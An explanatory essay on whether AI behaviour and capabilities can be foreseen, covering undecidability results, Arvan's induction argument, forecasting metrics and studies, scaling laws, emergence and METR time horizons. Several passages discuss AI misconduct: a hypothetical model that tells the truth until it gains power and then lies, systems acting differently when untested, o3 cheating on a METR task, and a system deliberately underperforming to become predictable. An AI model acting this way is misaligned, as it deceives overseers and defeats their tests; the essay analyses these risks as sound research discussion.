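A similar change happens when developers turn a language model into an agent. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu et al., 2026) proves that a single transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, cannot carry out every computation if it has fixed numerical precision. It cannot even do arithmetic on inputs of unlimited length. An agent that uses such networks in a loop, with tools and a memory that can grow, can carry out any computation. The undecidability theorems therefore apply to the agent but not to the model inside it. Melo and colleagues suggest stopping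 the agent after a fixed number of steps, which makes its behavior decidable again. This helps more in theory than in practice, because even one megabit of memory has two to the power of one million possible states.

Gumbau Mezquita objects that Melo and colleagues are checking the wrong thing, because an advanced AI may rewrite itself and a guarantee would have to cover whatever finite system it became next. Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can tell, in general, whether a safety property that holds now will survive a system's next change to itself. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a fixed finite system can be checked in principle, though perhaps not in any reasonable time.

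This is the most ambitious of the recent impossibility arguments, and self-modification is a serious problem for anyone who relies on a single test before release. But the proof about self-modification rests on Rice's theorem and has the same limit. It shows that no single procedure can work for all self-modifying systems, which leaves open the possibility of a system that accepts only changes from a class its designers have already proved safe. Gumbau Mezquita answers that such restrictions make the system somewhat less general. They probably do, but nobody has shown that an AI needs the lost generality to be useful.

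### Arvan's argument from untested cases

Developers who can't check every case have to generalize from the cases they test. The philosopher Marcus Arvan argues that this can never work for language models in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article from January 2025. His argument has two premises:

1. Researchers can observe a model in only a finite number of situations.
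2. Endlessly many functions fit any finite set of observations but differ elsewhere, and many of them are misaligned.

He concludes that no evidence can show which function a model has learned until it is too late. His example compares the rule "tell humans the truth" with a rule to tell the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then lie. Every observation before that date fits both rules. The date has passed, which eliminates that rule but not the same rule with a later date.

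The premises are true, but they apply to everything, including gravity and bridges. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point with emeralds in the 1950s. He defined a thing as "grue" if people examine it before some future date and find it green, or if they do not examine it by then and it is blue. The emeralds examined so far support "all emeralds are grue" and "all emeralds are green" equally well. If the argument showed that nobody can predict what a language model will do, it would also show that nobody can predict whether a bridge will hold.

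It would also undermine Arvan's own remedy. He thinks society can make AI behave adequately only in the way it does people, through police, military and social practices that reward good behavior and deter bad. But our only reason to believe that deterrence will work tomorrow is that it has worked before.

Some failures of ordinary software follow Arvan's pattern. Programs that stored the year as two digits worked correctly for decades and then got dates wrong in 2000. The difference was that programmers could search the code for two-digit years and fix most of them before the date arrived.

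Counting the functions that fit the data also reveals little about which one a model is likely to learn. Infinitely many curves pass through any ten points, but someone who fits a straight line to them may still predict the eleventh well. Training favors some of these functions over others. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) points out that networks often have to pass information through layers with fewer neurons than the layers before, which favors simpler models over ones that assume structure without evidence. A rule with an arbitrary date in it is more complicated than the same rule without one, so training is less likely to produce it unless there is some reason for the date.

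Part of Arvan's worry remains, though, because a preference for simplicity is not a guarantee. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) note that two networks can perform equally well on the training data but compute their answers in essentially different ways, and so behave differently on new inputs. They conclude that standard testing cannot give enough assurance for general systems in wide use. Bollig's second network is a small example of the problem.

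Arvan's example is also more worrying than Goodman's. An emerald has nothing to gain by turning blue on a certain date, but a system with unintended aims, if it could tell when people had lost the power to correct it, would have a reason to change its behavior then. Developers therefore can't dismiss such a change as an arbitrary complication, as they can most of the endless alternatives. But to know how likely it is, they need evidence about the system's aims, which Arvan's argument doesn't provide.

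### Which arguments separate AI from ordinary software

Vinge's principle is the only one of these arguments that depends on a system's ability. It separates systems that outperform their makers in some domain from systems that do not, whether they are trained or written by hand. People wrote Deep Blue's search procedure by hand, for example, and it played chess better than they did. The principle may matter more for future AI, because a general system could outperform its makers in many domains at once.

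A better basis for separating AI from ordinary software is how well developers can reason about the cases they have not tested. They can often find an argument that covers all of those cases together for written code, but usually not for a large trained model. The difference is one of degree, since some trained networks are small enough to analyze completely, and some old banking systems are so tangled that their owners have nearly given up reading them.

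A system that behaves differently when nobody is testing it is a harder case, though ordinary software can do this too. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognized an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. People at the company added that behavior on purpose, so they had foreseen it, and investigators could find it in the code. A trained model might acquire the same behavior without anyone choosing it, and nobody yet has a reliable way to find it by reading the model's parameters.

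## How unforeseeability can be measured

If trained models are harder to foresee than written programs only by degree, comparing them requires a number. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* provides one by expressing its definition of unpredictability as a formula. Other researchers have tested how well people, AI systems and outside programs forecast the behavior of models, mostly language models.

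### The formula

The formula concerns a system's *validity*, which means any measurable result that matters to its users, such as whether an answer is correct or a car arrives safely. For a system with no memory between requests, unpredictability is

Q = min(p̂ ∈ F_b) E[ S( p̂(V | i, s, u), v ) ]

Here i is one request, s is the system and u is the user. V is the validity of the result, which is not yet known, and v is the value it turns out to have, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure. The predictor p̂ uses information about the request, system and user to give each possible value of V a probability. The scoring rule S penalizes this forecast according to how far it is from v, and E averages the penalty over the requests that users make. F_b is the class of predictors allowed under a budget b, which may limit time, data, computing power or number of variables. The minimum is taken over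 this class, so Q is the average penalty of the best predictor in it.

A fuller version covers systems that change. The predictor knows the history up to time t and forecasts validity at time t + h. The horizon h is close to zero for an answer a chatbot is about to give, but it may be a year for a model that a company has not yet trained.

S should be a *proper scoring rule*, under which forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating the probability they really believe. A common one is the Brier score, (p̂ − v)². Suppose an event has probability q and a forecaster says r. The expected score is

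q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can eliminate (r − q)² by saying exactly q, but q(1 − q) remains whatever the forecast. For an event with probability 0.7, the best possible average score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A forecaster who says 50 percent averages 0.25, and one who says 100 percent averages 0.30.

If a chatbot chooses its words partly at random and gets a question right on seven attempts in ten, no forecaster can achieve an average squared error below 0.21 on that question. Developers can usually turn the randomness off, which removes this minimum. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* points out that a deterministic system has zero unpredictability if the class of predictors includes every computable function. By that standard, a payroll program and a language model with its randomness turned off are equally predictable, so any difference in how predictable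 they are must come from limits on the predictor.

### Winding roads and fog

The same researchers illustrate this with six imaginary self-driving systems, each with an average validity of 62.5 percent. System A's failures depend on how winding the road is and system B's on how foggy it is, so a simple formula with one variable can predict either system well. Predicting C or D takes both variables. The failures of E and F have no pattern that a simple formula could capture, and perhaps no pattern at all.

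A second variable can change how often a system succeeds. Suppose a car drives on four equally common grades of road, from straight (1) to very winding (4), and half of its journeys on each grade are in fog. In clear weather it fails only on grade 4, but in fog it fails on grades 3 and 4. It therefore succeeds in five of the eight conditions, or 62.5 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent in clear weather alone.

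| What the predictor knows | Best possible Brier score |
|---|---|
| Only the overall success rate | 0.234 |
| Whether there is fog | 0.219 |
| The grade of road | 0.063 |
| Both | 0 |

Someone who knows only the grade of road can be certain whether the car will fail on grades 1, 2 and 4. On grade 3, which accounts for a quarter of the journeys, they can only predict a 50 percent chance of failure, which scores 0.25 on each journey. The car is the same in every row. If its failures followed no pattern, the average score would stay at 0.234 however much the predictor knew about roads and fog.

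The Animal-AI Olympics, a competition that included navigation tasks in a simulated environment, gave a similar result with real agents. Researchers tried to predict whether each agent would complete each task. Predicting from the success rate of all the agents together gave a Brier score of 0.248, hardly better than always saying 50 percent. Using each agent's own success rate lowered the score to 0.176. Adding the reward's size, distance and position lowered it to 0.154, and using every available feature of the task only lowered it to 0.148. From the first score alone, a researcher might have concluded that the agents were close to random.

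### Why a predictable system may still be unsafe

A system that always fails has zero unpredictability, because a prediction of failure is always right. A car that crashed on every journey would score the same as one that never crashed, and a model that cheated every time, as o3 did on one of METR's tasks, would score the same as one that never cheated. Q therefore measures how well people can foresee a result, not whether they would want it.

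For this reason, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* recommends looking for systems that combine high validity with low unpredictability. This can involve a trade-off. In the Animal-AI Olympics, the agent Sparklemotion succeeded more often than the agent Juohmaru but was much less predictable, so a cautious user might reasonably prefer Juohmaru.

A system's outputs can be predictable when its failures are not, as with the program that always buys the cheapest ticket. If a spam filter marked every email as legitimate, anyone could foresee what it would do with the next email. But to foresee whether it would be wrong, they would have to work out whether the email was spam, which is the filter's job.

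The Brier score can also make rare failures look predictable. If a system fails once in 1,000 uses, a predictor that always says 99.9 percent will score about 0.001 without having any idea which uses will fail. Researchers therefore often report two other measures:

- **AUROC** is the probability that a predictor gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1.
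- **Calibration error** is the average gap between the stated chances and the actual success rates. If a predictor says 80 percent on many occasions, the system should succeed on about 80 percent of them.

The predictor that always says 99.9 percent has almost perfect calibration, but its AUROC is only 0.5.

### The validity envelope

An unreliable system can still be useful if people know when to trust it. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* defines a system's *validity envelope* as the largest set of conditions in which its predicted average validity is at least ω and the forecasting penalty is at most σ. The user chooses both limits. An operator can refuse any request outside the envelope or pass it to a person.

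Suppose the operator of the car on the winding roads wants it to succeed on at least 95 percent of its journeys. If the operator knows both the road and the weather, the envelope covers all five conditions in which the car succeeds, or 62.5 percent of journeys. If the operator knows only the grade of road, the envelope shrinks to grades 1 and 2, or half of the journeys. If the operator knows only the weather, there is no envelope, because even in clear weather the car fails a quarter of the time. Better forecasting therefore lets the operator use the same car for more journeys.

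*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment in which a small outside predictor estimated the chance that GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, would correctly put messy data into a standard format. The researchers rejected every request with an estimated chance of success below 1 percent. This avoided 46 percent of the failures and lost only 1.5 percent of the correct answers. The success rate was 55.2 percent across all requests and 69.2 percent among those that remained, a large improvement but still far from a safe zone.

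### How well people predict chatbots

*A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023) asked website visitors to estimate the chance that GPT-4 would answer each of 28 questions correctly. The penalty for each estimate was the log-loss, −ln(p), where p is the probability the player gave to what happened. A player who always says 50 percent receives a penalty of 0.69 per question. In Carlini's table of results, the players' average penalty is higher than 0.69 on 26 of the 28 questions.

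The players could still have been right most of the time, because log-loss heavily penalizes confident wrong answers. Someone who is 99 percent sure every time and right three times out of four gets an average log-loss of 1.16. The players had also chosen to take part, and Carlini invited readers to submit questions that reveal surprising strengths or weaknesses. If the original 28 questions were like that, people may predict everyday requests better than the game suggests.

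People predict a model's performance partly by generalizing from answers they have already seen. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of this from questions across 79 tasks. Each participant estimated the chance that a model would answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered another question, and could then revise the estimate. People generalized in consistent ways, and a small language model could predict fairly well when they would revise their estimates (AUROC 0.81).

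The chatbots' abilities did not follow the same pattern. Llama-2, a model from Meta, correctly tracked the positions of players in a puzzle about a soccer match, then failed a nearly identical puzzle. Vafa and colleagues show that this mismatch can make a stronger model worse in practice. For example, one model might do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the second model solve a hard problem may trust it with all mathematics, and so get more wrong answers than a user who gives the first model only arithmetic.

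To see how much this matters for real models, Vafa and colleagues simulated people's expectations and compared them with the answers of eight models. GPT-4 matched expectations best for users willing to rely on a model they thought had a 50 percent chance of being right. It came last for users who required 99 percent, with a score of 0.379, but the best score was only 0.392.

Asking a model to explain itself helps people predict its behavior only a little. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Seeing the model's explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, but it also raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), people predicted a chatbot's behavior poorly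 from its system prompt (its developer's standing instructions), and worse after reading its outputs. Their predictions improved when they saw a display of activity inside the network.

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's errors clustered in recognizable groups of questions. Teaching people these patterns helped them anticipate errors, although it did not measurably improve the accuracy of people and model working together. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) found that questions people consider easy tend to be easy for models too, though even large models make errors in every range of easy questions. According to *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, people make poor use of how difficult a question seems when they try to spot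 errors. Many chatbot errors therefore seem foreseeable even though users do not foresee them.

### Systems that forecast their own success

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 programming tasks, most of which required changes to several files. For each task, a separate agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success once before the work began, when it could read only the task and the existing code, and again after seeing the proposed solution.

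| Model | Tasks solved | Average forecast after seeing the solution | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts were the furthest from the truth. Forecasting 77 percent for every one of its tasks would give a Brier score of 0.47, much worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50 percent. Always forecasting 22 percent would give 0.17.

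This kind of overconfidence is fairly easy to correct. When Kaddour and colleagues rescaled GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts to fit its record, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01. But the AUROC stayed at 0.58, because rescaling does not change which tasks get the higher forecasts. The more serious weakness is that the agents could barely tell which solutions would work.

Seeing the solution did not help, which is also surprising because judging an output should be easier than anticipating it. In one task, the agent estimated a 45 percent chance of success beforehand because the work depended on the exact name of a browser setting that it could not look up. After reading a plausible solution, it raised the estimate to 82 percent, but the solution failed. With only 100 tasks, the differences in AUROC could be due to chance, but all three models showed the same pattern. Telling the agents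 to look for bugs reduced their overconfidence and may have helped Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 tell good solutions from bad ones.

Agents that forecast their own success during the work became less confident as it went on, but not in a useful way. Three quarters of the way through, Opus 4.5's average forecast was 17 percent, below its true success rate. Its confidence had fallen slightly more on the tasks it went on to solve than on those it failed.

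Self-prediction has worked better on shorter tasks. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to forecast their success on 1,140 small programming problems before trying them. Every model was overconfident, but most did better than chance at predicting which problems they would solve. In the GPT-3 experiment on messy data, the largest model's own estimates had a Brier score of 0.096, compared with 0.125 for the outside predictor (lower is better). OpenAI later found that training a model on human preferences made its calibration considerably worse, so training for other purposes can weaken a model's ability to predict its own success.

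*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives another reason not to train directly for predictability. A system rewarded for predicting its own results may learn to perform worse so that its results are easier to predict. In the extreme case, it would always fail and always predict that it will fail.

### Outside predictors

*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 simple outside predictors on each of 41 language models. Each predictor converted the text of an exam question into a list of numbers and estimated the model's chance of answering correctly, without seeing the answer. Most did about as well as guessing, and the best had an AUROC of about 0.7.

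Pacchiardi and colleagues rank the pairs by a practical version of the validity envelope, the share of questions that a pair can accept while keeping errors below a chosen limit. This prevents a model that always fails from ranking first. The best pairs did well with a limit of 20 percent, but that limit was not very demanding, since the strongest model already answered 75 percent of the questions correctly. The share fell drastically at 10 percent and was close to zero at limits stricter than 5 percent. Predictors trained on one set of exam questions were also less accurate at forecasting results on another.

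Describing what each question demands gave much better results. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) introduces 18 scales, mostly for abilities such as logical reasoning and areas of knowledge such as natural science. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions on each scale, usually from 0 to 5. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it has a 50 percent chance of success when the question's other demands are no higher. The scales make it possible to anticipate, for example, both results of a small reasoning model with abilities of more than 4 in mathematical and logical reasoning. It got 90.5 percent on a set of school mathematics problems that typically demand 1 or 2, and 13.3 percent on a set of olympiad problems that demand 4 or 5.

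For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues then trained a predictor on these ratings and a further rating of how hard each question is to answer by guessing. The average AUROC was 0.84 on familiar kinds of question, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks, while calibration error rose from 0.01 to 0.04. Once the questions were rated, processing the data for one model took about four seconds on a laptop processor. A predictor based on a language model was about as good on familiar questions, but it took around 300 hours on a graphics processor and lost more accuracy on new ones.

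These are the best results of any predictor described here, but the conditions were fairly favorable. The researchers removed questions with doubtful answers or uncertain grading, and the collection has few very hard questions and no agent tasks. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the same work, says the method predicts performance with about 88 percent accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model succeeds. OpenAI's o1 answered 84.3 percent of the questions correctly, so always predicting success for it would be 84.3 percent accurate.

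The scales do not explain all the improvement over PredictaBoard. Zhou and colleagues also tried a predictor that used only word embeddings, similar to some in PredictaBoard, and it had an AUROC of 0.74 on new tasks. Their collection ranges from very easy questions to olympiad problems, which probably makes successes and failures easier to tell apart. An AUROC from one set of tasks is therefore a poor guide to how predictable a system is on another.

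Researchers have begun to predict whether coding agents will succeed on individual tasks. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) does this from features of the task, the language model, and the software that connects the model to its tools. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) also finds that success is predictable, but its predictions partly use the correct solution to each task. A user with the solution would not need the agent, so this result is better evidence that the failures have a pattern than that anyone could have foreseen them.

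### Comparing written and trained systems

None of these experiments was designed to compare written programs with trained ones. They show that forecasting a language model's failures is difficult, but not that it is harder than forecasting an ordinary program's. To test whether unforeseeability separates the two, researchers would have to measure it in both the same way, with the same budget and on comparable tasks.

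Researchers could start with requests to change airline bookings. Several teams would write programs to handle the requests, and several others would train models to do so. The researchers would then choose programs and models with similar success rates, since the Brier score depends heavily on how often a system succeeds. Both groups would receive the same mix of routine and unusual requests. Some would be of a kind no predictor had seen, because a predictor's accuracy on familiar cases is weak evidence of its accuracy on new ones.

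Each predictor, whether an engineer or a statistical model, would see the same number of past runs, get the same amount of time, and have to forecast the output before the system ran. The time limit should be too short for the predictor to run a copy of the system, because the copy could reveal the output.

The test would be worth running twice. In one round, the predictors would see only records of past requests and results, and in the other they could also examine the program's code or the model's parameters. If written programs are easier to foresee because people can reason about their code, the extra access should improve predictions about programs much more than predictions about models. The improvement for programs could still be small if most failures come from strange requests and not from the code.

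A model might look hard to foresee only because it answers inconsistently, which error-incoherence measures more directly. To remove the effect of this randomness, researchers could run each request many times, estimate its chance of success q, and subtract the average of q(1 − q) from the Brier score. The remainder is the average of (p̂ − q)², where p̂ is the predicted chance of success. This is the part of the score due to the predictor's ignorance.

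The hardest requirement to meet is that the tasks be comparable. People use language models for almost anything, while most conventional programs do one job. Comparing a chatbot with a payroll program would confuse the effect of how each was made with the effect of how much each has to do. Chess would be a fairer test, because programmers have built strong engines both with handwritten scoring formulas and with trained networks. Predictors could try to forecast the positions in which each engine will choose a losing move. But chess leaves out the open-ended situations that worried Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and nobody has written a conventional program that can handle those.

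Researchers would also have to choose which results to forecast. A booking error and a leaked passport number each count as one failure in an average, although the leak is much worse. Serious failures therefore need their own forecasts, as in attempts to predict how often a model will misbehave after release. If serious failures are rare, even a large test may contain too few to compare the systems.

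If trained systems were harder to forecast than ordinary software even on tasks matched for breadth, that would be good evidence that foreseeability separates the two. If they were harder to forecast only because their tasks were broader, the engineers who say that all complex software is unforeseeable would have the better case. Neither result would settle whether the line should depend on aims instead.

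## Whether new capabilities can be foreseen before training

The people who order a payroll program decide what it will do before anyone writes it, whereas the developers of a language model decide how much text and computing power to use and find out what the model can do once they have trained it. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, similarly writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that modern AI techniques mostly harness something simple and hard to interpret, the training of a predictor on a very large body of data, although from afar they may look aimed at specific capabilities, as earlier software was. This difference from earlier software would matter much less if developers could work out before training which capabilities it will produce.

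### Scaling laws

They can work out one thing very well. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found that a language model's loss falls along a smooth curve as developers increase its size, its training text and the computing power they use. A fitted formula of this kind is a scaling law. DeepMind published a well-known one in 2022:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N⁰·³⁴ + 410.7/D⁰·²⁸

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. The first term estimates the loss that would remain however large the model, because text is not perfectly predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third as the amount of training text grows.

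DeepMind's model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99. With similar computing power, DeepMind could train a model a quarter of that size on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives that model a lower loss, 1.94. DeepMind built the model, called Chinchilla, and it outperformed Gopher. A year later, OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

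Few large engineering projects allow forecasts as good as those of a model's loss. But people buy models for what they can do, and the formula that predicts loss doesn't cover specific skills such as arithmetic, programming or hacking.

### Abilities that arrived unannounced

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports that loss improves predictably with scale, while particular abilities can appear abruptly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1 percent of the time. Accuracy was 8 percent at 13 billion parameters and 80 percent at 175 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, every version of Gopher below 6 billion parameters scored under 30 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. The full model scored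 60 percent.

Ganguli and colleagues compare predicting a specific capability to forecasting the weather, where a single day is harder to forecast than the average for a season. Any one task is a tiny part of the text a model predicts, so performance on it can improve a great deal while barely changing the average loss. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and the loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 0 as the model learns to add. The average loss then falls by only 0.00005, which is too little to notice on the loss curve.

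Later in 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues gave the phenomenon its usual name in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and added that nobody could have predicted such an ability simply by extrapolating from the smaller models. They collected dozens of cases, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. One test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on it, and extrapolating from GPT-3 would have suggested that size did not help, but Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later did better than chance.

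The definition combines two claims, but one can be true without the other. An ability may be absent in small models and present in large ones, yet still be predictable from better measurements of the small models.

### All-or-nothing scoring

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the jumps come mostly from how researchers score the answers. For example, a ten-token answer might count as correct only if all ten tokens are right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

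| Accuracy per token | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

Accuracy per token rises by less than a quarter from the first row to the last, while the score rises eightfold. If accuracy per token were 0.5, the model would get about one answer in a thousand right. A researcher with 100 test questions would probably see no correct answers and conclude that the model lacked the ability.

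Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens separated each answer from the correct one, and the sudden jump became a gradual improvement. In BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92 percent of the claimed cases of emergence appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. Schaeffer and colleagues also made abilities seem to emerge in small image-recognition networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule. Wei and colleagues had already mentioned that scoring by exact match might hide gradual gains.

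This explains many of the jumps, but predicting a jump is harder than explaining it afterwards. The forecaster has to know in advance which smooth measure matters for a task, and some tasks have no convenient one. On a multiple-choice question, for instance, the score depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. A model that gives the right option a 30 percent chance will choose it if the three wrong options have about 23 percent each, but not if one of them has 40 percent. To predict the score, a forecaster has to know how each option's probability will change with model size.

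### Thresholds, random seeds and failed fits

Later experiments gave good evidence that some jumps are real and not produced by the scoring method. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and compared them by loss instead of size. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size. On several tests, including MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems, scores stayed near chance until the loss fell below about 2.2 and then began to rise. On MMLU the threshold remained when they used the Brier score, which gives partial credit. Knowing the threshold helps a forecaster, but finding it requires a model that has already crossed it, and the figure of 2.2 applies only to the text and tokenization these researchers used.

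Rosie Zhao and colleagues proposed a different explanation in 2025. They trained many small networks that differed only in their seed, the number that determines a network's random starting parameters. The tasks were artificial, such as handling longer sequences than the training examples contained. On some tasks, some networks learned the task and the rest did not, and the share that learned it changed gradually as the networks grew.

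Suppose 10 percent of training runs produce an ability at one model size and 60 percent at the next. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 54 percent chance (0.9 × 0.6) of seeing a failure followed by a success, which would make the ability seem to appear suddenly. A company usually can't afford to train its largest model more than once, so even if it understood the trend perfectly, it could forecast only a probability of success.

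Researchers have also tried to predict ordinary test scores directly. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) first uses a series of small models to predict a larger model's loss on a task, then converts that loss into accuracy. For models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, the forecasts came within 2 percentage points on four of eight tasks and missed by an average of 6.9 points on the other four. Scores on those four also varied a lot between neighboring checkpoints of the same model, which limits how precise any forecast of them can be.

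In 2025, Nicholas Lourie and colleagues reanalyzed published data on a wider range of tasks, with much less encouraging results. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* reports that scores followed a simple trend in only 39 percent of cases, and that seemingly minor changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. OpenAI had been able to predict GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. But on a test of judging whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out, larger models had been doing progressively worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

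These results are compatible because extrapolation works for some tasks and fails for others. So far, developers mostly learn which tasks are which by training the larger model. Reporting only the successes makes capabilities look more foreseeable than they are.

The word "emergence" has caused some of the confusion. David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell objected in 2025 that in the study of complex systems, the word does not mean a surprising jump in a score. In physics, a property of many parts is emergent if a few high-level quantities can replace the detailed description, as temperature and pressure do for the molecules of a gas. To show that addition had emerged in this sense, researchers would have to find some compact new organization inside the network, such as a procedure for carrying digits. They can't tell from a score of 80 percent whether the model has such a procedure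 or has memorized a large number of sums. The difference matters for foresight because a model that has learned to carry digits, unlike one that has memorized sums, will probably handle numbers nobody tested.

### Gains from reinforcement learning

Most of this research is about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Since 2024, much of developers' progress has come from reinforcement learning, especially in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer.

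Devvrit Khatri and colleagues studied whether those gains follow a curve too, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). They used more than 400,000 hours of processor time to compare training recipes. A model's success rate on held-out problems followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then leveling off at a ceiling. By fitting this curve to the early part of a run, they correctly predicted the result of a run of 100,000 processor hours. But different recipes had different ceilings, and the held-out problems resembled the training problems, so a company can use the method to predict what more of the same training will achieve, but not what a new recipe will achieve or how far skill at mathematics problems will carry over to other tasks.

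Capability trends can shift when training recipes change. The research organization Epoch AI combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and reinforcement learning became prominent. A straight-line forecast from the previous two years would have been too low. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* adds that the measures showing a speed-up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reward correct ones. A forecaster who understood the importance of automatic checking in early 2024 might have predicted where progress would be fastest, though not necessarily how fast it would be.

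The same reasoning can be used to forecast a slowdown. If reinforcement learning takes 1 percent of a company's computing power, the company can increase that share's computing power tenfold by adding 9 percent to its total. Once reinforcement learning takes half, the same tenfold increase requires a total five and a half times as large. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, predicted for this reason that progress would probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

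### Time horizons

That post was about progress in METR's time horizon, the most widely used measure for forecasting AI agents. METR pays skilled people to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each task takes them. For each model, METR fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of that time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. It measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

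METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* introduced the time horizon measure in March 2025, when the best model had a horizon of about an hour. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR also noted that they might have started doubling every three to five months in 2024, but it had only six data points for this.

Twenty months later, in November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week (40 hours), and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The slowdown that the LessWrong post expected has not yet appeared.

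| Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 7 months | about 7 hours |
| 5 months | 16 hours |
| 3 months | about 100 hours |

The long-run trend was based on far more data, but its prediction was too low by a factor of nearly six. The result fell within the speculative range of 16 to 100 hours, though that range was too wide for very precise planning.

The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Long tasks are especially scarce, and METR warned in May 2026 that its task set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.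 It has since added longer tasks.

Equal steps on the chart also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. This may explain some of the rapid early growth. The forum essay *General capability* suggests that the speed-ups in METR's chart and Epoch AI's index both come from a shared quirk of how people build tests. If so, the agreement between the two is weaker support than it looks.

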